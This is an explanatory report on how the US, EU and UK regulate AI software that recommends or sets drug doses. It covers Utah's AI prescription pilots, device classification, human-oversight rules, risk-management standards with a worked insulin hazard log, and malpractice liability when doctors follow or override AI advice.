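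Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would give the FDA more flexibility by letting it evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. It would also split responsibility for AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health records technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). Comments were due by 1 December 2026. Faster review could get a fix for a dosing fault to patients sooner, but it could also speed up the release of a faulty update.

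### Can a state waive the federal rules?

Utah has allowed AI to renew prescriptions, and in one pilot to write them, by suspending enforcement of state rules. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026, Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh argued that this raises the federal legal questions of whether the software is a medical device and whether software may authorise a prescription at all. Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, explains the argument in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

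If the software is a device, it would typically need FDA authorisation before use, even in a pilot. Gerke says Doctronic's tool does not appear to have gone through this review. Doctronic cannot easily rely on the decision-support exemption, because no professional reviews each renewal beforehand in the later stages of its pilot.

Gerke's other point rests on the federal statute on dispensing drugs, which requires a prescriber to authorise a refill and describes the prescriber as a "practitioner licensed by law". She takes the plain meaning to be a licensed human. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the product. The bill is some evidence that its sponsors see an obstacle in current law, though they may only want to remove doubt.

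Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). This view has some merit, because states decide who may practise. But the "licensed by law" wording requires a licence, and a waiver that suspends a licensing rule is not obviously one. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services, which would better meet that requirement but would not settle whether the same software is also a device.

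Federal law protects practitioners' freedom to prescribe legally marketed devices as they see fit. This protection doesn't cover a product that needed authorisation and never received it.

Utah's agreements leave open whether the software needs federal authorisation. Holland & Knight lists only state laws among those Utah agreed not to enforce against Expect Fitness, including its telehealth act and parts of its pharmacy and medical practice acts. It describes similar relief for August AI. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that "we try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

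The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Gerke says that the FDA has taken no enforcement action and that the outcome depends on how the agency reads the statute. The pilot can therefore continue, but this doesn't establish that it is lawful, and a later administration could take a different view.

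Nolla Health's acne pilot looks harder to defend than Doctronic's. The app scans a patient's face, scores the acne and picks a treatment, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, and software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption. Utah set aside its rule that only a licensed prescriber may prescribe, though each prescription will still carry a clinician's name. The name may get the prescription through a pharmacy's computer system, but it probably doesn't make a clinician who played no part in the decision its author.

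The federal objection would be stronger for software that sets doses. Gerke says it would be dangerous to include drugs that need individualised doses in an automated refill system, and the FDA lists an insulin dose calculator for patients as an example of a device. A state could suspend its own pharmacy rules for such a product, but it cannot suspend federal rules.

The federal government can permit early use. Under its TEMPO pilot, the FDA plans to use enforcement discretion for digital devices that treat chronic conditions within a Medicare programme. This means it can choose not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorisation or the rules on experimental devices. The FDA expects to choose up to 10 makers in each of four clinical areas, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA Unveil a Digital Health Pilot for Chronic Conditions*. The pilot answers the objection about who may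 grant permission, but patients still receive a product before the FDA has completed its usual review.

Federal policy may eventually override stricter state rules. The Medicare agency's November roadmap outlines a competency-based FDA route that may displace state requirements that differ from the FDA's, according to the National Law Review. A state might then be unable to require that a physician review every AI prescription. The roadmap is not binding, so this conflict has not yet arisen.

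### European Union: a device even when a doctor decides

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can check. In 2017 its Court of Justice considered a Philips program that used patients' data to help doctors detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that such a function makes software a medical device, even though the software doesn't act on the body itself. Storing or transmitting records does not by itself make software a medical device.

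Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, the class of such software depends on what a wrong decision could do.

| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Less than serious harm | IIa |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |

For all three classes, an independent assessor called a notified body must be involved before sale. Read literally, the rule could put almost any insulin software in class III, because a large overdose can kill. But under EU guidance, the class also depends on the patient's condition and how much the software contributes to the decision, so software that only informs a doctor can fall into a lower class than software that determines treatment. A separate rule puts closed-loop systems in class III if their own measurements largely determine how the device treats the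 patient.

Even the transparent insulin calculator is likely to count as a medical device in the EU if it calculates a dose for a particular patient. The regulation also requires makers to control risks in a set order, starting with safe design and ending with warnings. A maker that knew staff sometimes enter the wrong weight would therefore need to consider adding a check on the weight before relying on the doctor to notice the error.

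### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk, and adds duties for it, if it is a medical device or a safety component of one and must be assessed by a notified body. Most AI dosing software meets these conditions, but a calculator that only follows rules written by people probably isn't AI under the Act.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, the people responsible must be able to:

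- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A reject button on insulin software would meet only part of this requirement. A doctor could use it to reject a dose of 72 units, but would struggle to interpret that dose without seeing that the software used a weight of 180 kg. Under Article 26, the hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so it would be hard to justify giving the task to a junior doctor who isn't allowed to change a consultant's insulin plan.

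These requirements were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, a hospital can rely on the device regulation but cannot yet demand compliance with Article 14 as a legal duty. The duties could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law.

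The Act also has a counterpart to the US change control plan. If a maker sets out future changes to a learning system in advance and the notified body assesses them, those changes don't count as a substantial modification that needs a new assessment. The maker must still meet the device regulation's rules on changes.

### United Kingdom: older classes and a test programme

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which took their device classes from an older EU directive. That directive had no rule like Rule 11, so software that only informs treatment often falls into class I. For class I, the maker declares that its product complies and registers it without an outside assessment. Software that controls an insulin pump belongs in a higher class and needs an outside assessment.

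If the sepsis system only advised, it could therefore face a lighter check in Great Britain than in the EU or the United States. The MHRA has said it intends to move much of this software into higher classes. For now, Great Britain also accepts many devices with an EU mark, so a product may already have passed the stricter European assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers, regulators and the health service use real products to work through difficult regulatory questions. They might examine how to detect invented answers or how to monitor a model once hospitals use it. Unlike Utah's waivers, the Airlock does not let a maker skip authorisation.

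None of the five products in the Airlock's first group was built to set doses. The closest was AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a language model that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines, because its answers can include a dose. That experience is useful for chatbots that quote vetted text, but much less useful for software that titrates doses. An Airlock case on insulin could examine whether nurses notice a dose based on the wrong patient weight, and how large a change in a model's doses should trigger a new assessment.

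### How much each regime relies on an override

All three regimes assume that a clinician who can refuse a dose makes software safer, but they attach different legal consequences to it.

| | Software that only advises | Software that doses by itself | Role of the clinician's override |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | Device, usually with FDA authorisation before sale | Helps decide whether device law applies at all |
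| European Union | Usually class IIa or higher | Often class III | Can lower the class; the AI Act will require it for high-risk systems from August 2028 |
| Great Britain | Often class I, self-declared | Usually a higher class, with an outside assessment | Often decides whether anyone outside the company checks the product before sale |

The US exemption relies on the clinician most heavily, but only for less urgent decisions. If a doctor has time to review the basis of the advice, the software may reach hospitals without FDA review. For urgent decisions, the FDA does not treat the doctor's review as a sufficient reason for exemption. This distinction fits the evidence from simulations better than a blanket exemption for advice would, but it assumes that doctors will use the extra time to check the advice.

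The EU relies on the doctor least, because it requires the maker to reduce risks in the design before counting on the user. From August 2028, high-risk AI will also have to let the doctor override it, but this will not exempt it from assessment. Great Britain also requires safe design in principle. For class I software, however, the company judges whether it has met this requirement, so a doctor may be the first person outside the company to test that judgement.

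None of the three sets a minimum rate at which doctors must catch wrong doses. A maker could meet the EU's duty to make users aware of automation bias with good training and a clear screen, even if doctors still missed half of the wrong doses. Regulators can ask for usability studies, and if those studies used planted errors, regulators could also ask for a catch rate, which a hospital could measure again a year later.

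## Standards for risk management, validation and reporting

Device law mostly sets goals, such as reducing risks as far as possible, and leaves makers to show how they met them. Makers usually do this by following technical standards, which are methods that expert committees have agreed and published. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it. Hospitals have their own standards and guidance because a well-made product can still do harm if staff record patients' weights carelessly.

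| Standard or guidance | Who follows it | Edition in use in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (risk management) | Device makers | 2019 | Voluntary, but regulators accept it as evidence |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 (its machine-learning companion) | Makers of devices that use machine learning | 2026 | Voluntary guidance |
| IEC 62304 (software life cycle) | Makers of device software | 2006, amended 2015 | Voluntary, but regulators accept it as evidence |
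| DCB0129 (clinical safety) | Makers of health software for the NHS in England | Version 4.2, 2018 | NHS bodies must have regard to it, and buyers expect it |
| DCB0160 (clinical safety) | Organisations that deploy the software | Version 3.2, 2018 | Legal duty to have regard to it |
| BS 30440 (validation of healthcare AI) | Makers, with outside auditors | 2023 | Voluntary, but buyers can require it |
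| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (responsible use of AI) | US hospitals | 2025 | Voluntary |
| DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI (study reporting) | Researchers | 2022, 2020 and 2020 | Voluntary, but many journals require them |

### Risk management and the order of controls

ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and checks that the reductions work. According to ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the standard covers software that is itself a medical device and applies to every phase of a device's life cycle. The manufacturer keeps the results in a risk management file, which assessors can inspect.

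The standard defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Makers often split the probability into two parts:

probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, such as a patient receiving far too much insulin. P₂ is the chance that this situation causes harm, such as a coma.

If a maker follows the European version of ISO 14971, its product is legally presumed to meet the matching safety requirements of EU device law. The FDA also recognises the standard, according to Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, a guide from a software vendor. A maker can use another method but must then persuade the assessor that it is as good. Some form of risk management is compulsory either way. For example, US quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a quality-system standard that requires risk management, since February 2026.

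ISO 14971 requires the maker's top management to set a policy on how much risk is acceptable, as ISO (2026) notes in the final draft of the standard's machine-learning companion. The standard sets no limit itself, so two makers of insulin software can both comply while accepting different rates of severe hypoglycaemia.

The standard is more prescriptive about how to reduce a risk. The British standards body BSI explains in *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* that the maker should preferably design the device so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. If that is impossible, the maker adds protective measures to the device or its manufacture. The last option is safety information, such as warnings and instructions. Trevino, writing for quality auditors, also includes user training in this last option.

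For a mistyped patient weight, a safer design would take the weight directly from a connected scale. A protective measure would block the first dose until a second source agrees with the weight. Safety information would mean showing the weight prominently beside the dose and training staff to check it. Merely assuming that the clinician will notice the error ranks below all three, because the maker has done nothing to control the risk. The maker can rely on safety information only after considering the two better options, and must still show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

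### The machine-learning companion

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning software and adds no requirements. A general guide from 2020 covers all kinds of medical devices. Work on the successor to this guide began in July 2026, according to *Medical devices*, a record from the German standards body DIN.

The companion's most practical part is a table of 15 kinds of hazard with possible causes, harms and controls, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) by NSF, a testing and certification organisation. One of the hazards is overtrust, so a maker who uses the table has to consider automation bias from the start. The companion also has a six-level scale of autonomy, and makers following it should plan for changes after release, including what would trigger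 retraining and when to return to an earlier version.

In the final draft, ISO recommends setting a model's pass mark before development begins, because test results could otherwise influence where the maker sets it. ISO also distinguishes the pass mark from the limit on acceptable risk. For example, insulin software might have to come within 1.2 units of an expert panel's doses on average. It could do so and still be too dangerous, because rare large errors barely change an average.

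The companion guidance to ISO 14971 excludes devices that use language models or other generative AI. A chatbot that counts as a device is therefore covered by the standard but not by the guidance. NSF criticises the exclusion as hard to apply to mixed systems. The Shanghai insulin software is one such system because it combines a language model with reinforcement learning. Its maker would have to decide how much of the guidance applies and justify that decision in the risk file.

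### Building and testing the software

IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how a manufacturer develops, tests and maintains the software in a medical device. It has three safety classes. Software belongs in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause an injury but not a serious one, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes need more rigorous development controls, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide* explains. Software that calculates insulin doses would normally be in class C.

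The 2015 amendment lets the maker consider protections outside the software, such as hospital procedures, when it chooses the class. A maker might justify a lower class, which requires less detailed design and testing, by arguing that doctors check every dose. If doctors turned out to miss half of the wrong doses, the lower class would have been a mistake, but the software might already be in use in dozens of hospitals.

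The standard also requires the maker to carry safety measures from the risk file into the software. For example, if the file calls for a block on the first dose until two weights agree, the maker has to write the block into the software's requirements and test it. Without that requirement, software that receives 180 kg and returns 72 units would pass its tests, because the multiplication is correct. The standard does not cover validation, the check that the finished product meets its users' needs.

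A second edition of IEC 62304 is being prepared, but sources disagree on its progress. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Health software*, a national record of the project, lists it at the committee-draft stage. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, an engineering company's blog, gives May 2026 as the start of the final-draft phase. The 2006 edition with its amendment is the safe reference until the second is published. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that two levels would replace the three classes, with B and C merged into the stricter level. Guidance on AI would go into an annex without mandatory requirements, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2 medical software changes*.

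### Clinical safety in the NHS

England has one standard for companies that make health software and another for organisations that use it. DCB0129 requires the maker to appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician responsible for the safety work. The maker must also keep a hazard log, which records what could go wrong and what prevents it, and use it to write a safety case. DCB0160 requires the hospital to do the same for its own wards. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), an NHS England guide for organisations that use health software, presents these two standards and ISO 14971 as the ones that shape this work. Dosing software that is a medical device can need files for both the DCB standards and ISO 14971.

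The AI and Digital Regulations Service, an official advice service, tells developers that the NHS cannot use a product that fails DCB0129, but the legal duty is weaker. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the 2018 versions, which means they must consider them and need a good reason to depart from them. Parliament has since changed the law so that a standard can carry a duty to comply, from July 2025, and that duty can extend to IT suppliers, from February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers only when it revises DCB0129 and DCB0160.

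That revision has started. A consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and the 2018 versions stay in use until new ones appear, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England accepts that the 2018 versions do not adequately address the risks of AI. Its 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and consistently found the current means of enforcing them insufficient.

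### A hazard-log entry for a mistyped weight

This invented entry is for a hospital that starts 10,000 patients a year on insulin dosed by weight. It assumes that staff record at least double the true weight for one patient in 1,000, and that one in five of the resulting overdoses causes severe hypoglycaemia. The hospital has decided to accept fewer than one such case in ten years.

| Field | Entry |
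|---|---|
| Hazard | The software recommends far too much insulin |
| Cause | Someone types 180 kg for an 80 kg patient |
| Harm | Severe hypoglycaemia, with seizure, coma or death |
| Severity | Major, because a patient could die |
| Likelihood without controls | 10 overdoses a year, 2 of them causing severe hypoglycaemia |
| Control 1: design | Connected scales send the weight for 80% of patients, which leaves 2 overdoses |
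| Control 2: protection | The software blocks the first dose until a second weight or the patient's home insulin agrees, which stops 90% of the rest and leaves 0.2 |
| Control 3: information | The screen shows the weight beside the dose, and doctors catch half of the remaining errors, which leaves 0.1 |
| Remaining risk | 0.02 cases of severe hypoglycaemia a year, or one in 50 years |
| Evidence | Records from the scales, tests of the block with deliberately wrong weights, and doctors' results on planted errors |

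The hospital could delete the doctor's check from this entry and still meet its limit, at one case in 25 years. If the doctor is the only control, the result depends entirely on how many errors she catches.

| Share of overdoses the doctor catches | Severe hypoglycaemia |
|---|---|
| 45% | About one case a year |
| 83% | One case in three years |
| 95% | One case in ten years |

Even at the 83% catch rate found in the Imperial College simulation, the hospital would have more than three times as many cases as it accepts. The entry's evidence field would also be empty unless somebody had measured the catch rate on the hospital's own wards.

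The controls in the full entry may be less independent than the risk calculation requires. Staff are most likely to type an estimated weight for a patient who cannot stand on a scale, perhaps because he arrived unconscious. This patient may also have no earlier weight in the record, have no relative to ask about his home insulin, and be unable to object to the dose. If staff override the block for such patients and it stops only 30% of the errors that the scales do not prevent, severe hypoglycaemia rises to one case in about seven years, which is over the limit. Tests of the block therefore need to include patients about whom the hospital knows very little.

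Hospitals also fill in these logs inconsistently. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) finds enormous variation in the columns for existing controls and initial risk. Under the official guidance, hospitals estimate the initial risk after counting "retained" controls, but the guidance doesn't define that term. If one hospital counts its doctors' usual checks as a retained control and another doesn't, the first could record an initial risk of 0.34 cases a year and the second 2 cases a year for the same software. A reader comparing the logs would mistake this difference in counting for a difference in safety between the hospitals' wards.

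If software learned its doses from records, someone also has to link each hazard in the log to tests of the model. The purpose of the AMLAS method is to make that link.

### Certificates for products and for hospitals

BS 30440, a British standard published in 2023, lets an outside auditor check a healthcare AI product from conception through development, validation and deployment to monitoring. BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023) lists the standard as current. An audit can lead to a certificate, which a hospital could ask for when buying insulin software, but the certificate does not authorise the sale of a device. It is most useful where the law requires little, as with software that a maker can place in class I in Great Britain on its own declaration. BSI publishes the standard and also has a certification business, so it gains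 if buyers demand certificates.

In the United States, most of the comparable guidance is addressed to hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025. *RUAIH* recommends that hospitals set up oversight of AI, protect patients' data, train staff, look for bias, monitor performance and report safety events. It also recommends that they ask vendors how they tested a tool, check it on local data where possible, and check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork. A dosing system would therefore be among the tools checked most often.

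The advice on reporting could fill a gap. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to treat unsafe recommendations as safety events even when nobody is harmed, and to share them, without names, through an independent body. When a doctor rejects a recommendation of 72 units for an 80 kg man, usually nobody outside her hospital learns of it. If 50 hospitals each reported two such cases a year, the maker could see a pattern that no single hospital would recognise. But reporting is voluntary, and a busy doctor who has just prevented an error has little reason to fill in a form.

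Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that the Joint Commission launched the certification in June 2026. It is voluntary and covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but not individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore be using dosing software that nobody outside the company that makes it has assessed.

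Many hospitals would struggle to follow the guidance. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research in which 61% of US hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally and 44% had checked it for bias on their own data. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and according to the article, small hospitals will probably buy finished products and trust the vendor's assurances. As of April, the Joint Commission did not require hospitals to follow the guidance for accreditation.

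### Reporting guidelines for studies

Researchers who test dosing software on patients also have checklists to follow for what a published protocol or paper should contain. These extend older checklists for medical research, and many journals require authors to complete one.

| Stage | Guideline | Examples of what a dosing study should report |
|---|---|---|
| Early live use in a small number of patients | DECIDE-AI (2022) | How often clinicians departed from the recommendations and why, what errors occurred, and whether the software changed during the study |
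| Protocol for a trial | SPIRIT-AI (2020) | How weights and glucose readings will reach the software, and what happens if one is missing |
| Completed randomised trial | CONSORT-AI (2020) | Which version of the software the trial used, what training users needed, and what an analysis of its errors found |

DECIDE-AI has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. It would suit a study like the 16-patient insulin pilot in Shanghai, where the main questions are whether the software works on live data and how doctors use it. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to SPIRIT, the standard checklist for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to CONSORT, its counterpart for trial results. SPIRIT and CONSORT both have new editions from 2025, so researchers who use the AI items from 2020 have to match them to the newer lists.

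The items address problems that make dosing studies hard to interpret, such as not knowing which software version a trial tested or why clinicians overrode it.

None of the three checklists certifies that a product is safe. Suppose three of 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia and the paper described every case, its cause and the doctors' response. The paper could satisfy DECIDE-AI completely even if its results meant that nobody should use the software. A safe product may also have a badly reported trial. A hospital that reads "reported in accordance with CONSORT-AI" in a brochure can conclude only that it will probably find the facts in the paper.

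### Numbers that the standards leave open

None of these standards and guidelines sets a minimum rate at which clinicians must catch wrong doses, a minimum number of patients for a pilot, or a maximum error for a recommended dose. NSF finds that the machine-learning companion mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift as considerations but does not develop either. Under the reporting guidelines, researchers should explain how they chose their sample size, so a pilot of ten patients complies if they explain why they chose that number.

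It makes sense to leave the numbers open, because one error rate would not suit both acne cream and heparin. But this also lets the company seeking to sell the software largely choose its own pass mark. Other safety standards show that more precision is possible.

Guidance for industrial plants from HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, assumes that an operator will typically fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. A company can claim one in 100 at best, and only if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them. If the doctor is the only control, applying the one-in-ten figure to the hazard log would give one case of severe hypoglycaemia in five years, twice the rate the hospital accepts. A plant operator usually has an alarm to respond to, but a doctor who sees a dose of 72 units may have none,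 so doctors could well fail more often.

A similar default for dosing software would rightly put the burden of proof on the maker. The maker could assume that clinicians catch no more than, say, half of wrong doses, unless it had measured a higher rate with planted errors. These tests would need more participants than usual. FDA guidance from 2016 on usability testing recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If all 15 caught a planted error, the true catch rate could still be as low as 82%. To support the 95% catch rate that the hospital in the example needs, 59 doctors would all have to catch the error.

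A limit on dose error is harder to set than a limit on measurement error. ISO 15197, the standard for home glucose meters, requires at least 95% of readings to fall within 0.83 mmol/L of the laboratory's value at low glucose levels and within 15% at higher ones. The committee could set those limits because a laboratory can measure the true glucose level, but no laboratory test can determine the right insulin dose, and even senior physicians disagree about it.

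Experts agree much more about gross errors. A standard could therefore require that no more than one first dose in 10,000 be over twice what an expert panel would give. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test cases without one such error. Past records could supply that many cases, but no panel could review them all. A separate program could instead compare each recommendation with the dose that later stabilized the patient's glucose, and the panel would judge only the cases where the two differed widely.

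## Who is liable when a dose is followed or overridden

Software that meets every standard will still sometimes recommend a harmful dose, and the injured patient may sue the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker. In the United States and Germany, a malpractice claim against a doctor generally requires proof that she owed the patient a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A US doctor meets her duty if she meets the standard of care, which is the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would give. If software recommended a dose, the court also has to decide how much weight to give to her following or overriding the recommendation.

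### Standard and unusual doses

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out the possible cases, using the example of bevacizumab, a drug for ovarian cancer with a standard dose of 15 mg per kilogram every three weeks. *AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) puts the unusual dose at 75 mg. The table assumes that only one of the two doses suits the patient, and that a doctor who rejects one gives the other.

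| Software recommends | Right dose for this patient | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg (standard) | 15 mg | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| 15 mg (standard) | 75 mg | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| 75 mg (unusual) | 75 mg | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| 75 mg (unusual) | 15 mg | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

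On this analysis, the doctor risks liability only if she departs from standard care and the patient is injured. In two of the four injury cases, the patient has no good claim against her, even though the dose was wrong. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" legal use of AI was to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway.

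Insulin rarely has a single standard dose. The German guideline's usual range gives an 80 kg patient 24 to 40 units a day, so a doctor who changes 38 units to 30 stays within accepted practice and takes little legal risk. The table matters for doses outside such a range. If staff have recorded this patient's weight as 180 kg by mistake and the doctor confirms the 72 units the software recommends, she has followed advice that is both wrong and unusual. The software's advice would be a poor defence if a competent doctor would have noticed the error in the weight.

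### The law since 2019

In 2019 Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on medical AI. In June 2026 Michelle Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, that courts had not decided whether an AI company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one had brought them the question. Doctors remain accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC (2026). The 2026 review *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* says that doctors may eventually be liable for ignoring AI if its use becomes standard care.

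A hospital can be liable for the negligence of its employees, who usually include nurses. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, so it may be harder to hold the hospital liable for a doctor's decision. A patient could also argue that the hospital was careless in choosing or checking the software. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) says that new California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for AI in clinical care.

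Manufacturers are generally liable for injuries caused by defects in their products, even if they took care. US courts have mostly hesitated to apply this rule to health software, partly because a doctor makes the final decision. The doctor's power to override a recommended dose therefore helps shift liability from the manufacturer to the doctor.

A patient's ability to sue the maker also depends on how the FDA authorised the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe, although a patient may still be able to sue if the maker broke federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device that the FDA cleared as equivalent to an older one. Someone injured by a design fault in the MiniMed 670G, which had premarket approval, would find it harder to sue than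 someone injured by a similar fault in the Omnipod 5, which had 510(k) clearance. Neither could blame a doctor for approving the automatic dose, because both devices deliver these doses without a doctor approving each one.

The European Union has gone further towards holding manufacturers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The court can ease this burden somewhat if the technology makes proof too difficult.

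### Why a doctor might choose the worse dose

A doctor who wants to avoid being sued may not choose the dose that is most likely to help. Suppose she believes that the unusual dose is right with probability q, and that either dose injures the patient if it is wrong. Suppose also that injured patients win 5% of claims over standard doses and 50% of claims over unusual ones. If every injured patient sues, her chances of losing a case are

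standard dose: q × 0.05

unusual dose: (1 − q) × 0.5

The legal risks of the two doses are equal when q, the probability that the unusual dose is right, is about 0.91. If the clinician is 80% sure that the unusual dose is right, the standard dose is four times as likely to injure the patient, but the unusual one carries two and a half times the legal risk. At that level of confidence, she has a legal reason to choose the standard dose even though it is probably wrong, whether that means accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

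This pressure is weaker where specialists already recognise the exception, because an expert witness could explain, for example, why a patient with spasm in the brain's arteries needed a high blood pressure. It is stronger when only the software's analysis of past records supports the dose, as with the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor. Those are also the cases where such software might improve on current practice, if its recommendations are right.

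Doctors may respond to the risk of liability by not consulting the software. *Liability Concerns* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2023) describes a mathematical model by Dai and his colleagues in which physicians overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them, while liability discourages them from consulting it in uncertain cases. A doctor who consults the software and then overrides it creates evidence that a lawyer can use against her. If the hospital displays a recommended dose on every insulin order, she can't avoid this by choosing not to consult the software.

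The incentive could change as AI becomes familiar. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before holding doctors liable for rejecting it. US courts also commonly protect doctors who follow a practice that a respectable minority of physicians accept, which should for some time protect those who keep to older methods.

### Experiments with potential jurors

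When a US malpractice case goes to trial, the outcome often depends on whether jurors find the doctor's decision reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied such judgments using a version of the bevacizumab example. In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard 900 mg of a chemotherapy drug every three weeks or 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. In all four stories, the treatment harmed the patient.

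Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers excluded about a third of them, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, but the results held with everyone included.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, and a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

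| Who judged | Standard dose, as advised | Standard dose, against advice | Unusual dose, as advised | Unusual dose, against advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics fit 6.07.)

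In 2020, following the advice raised the average reasonableness rating by about 1.2 points, and giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7. Participants rated the doctor who gave 4,500 mg on the software's advice as more reasonable than the one who refused and gave 900 mg. This contradicts part of the legal analysis, which predicts that a doctor risks liability by giving an unusual dose but not by refusing it. A jury that thought like these participants might be harder on a doctor for stopping an extreme dose, which most doctors in the Imperial College simulation said they would do.

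Three years later, in 2023, the effect among US adults was much smaller, and following the advice added only about 0.4 points. The researchers excluded nearly half of the people in that sample, so the difference may not reflect a change in public opinion. Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting unusual advice as statistically equivalent in all three groups. However, their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. Among US adults, that is roughly 0.8 points, about twice the effect of following the advice. A safer conclusion is that they found no clear difference.

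All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who overrode standard advice and gave an unusual dose. A doctor may have to do this when she knows something that isn't in the record. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that if she is confident the standard dose will harm the patient, the risk of harm should outweigh the legal incentive to give it. If she wrote down her reason at the time, she would have something to show a jury.

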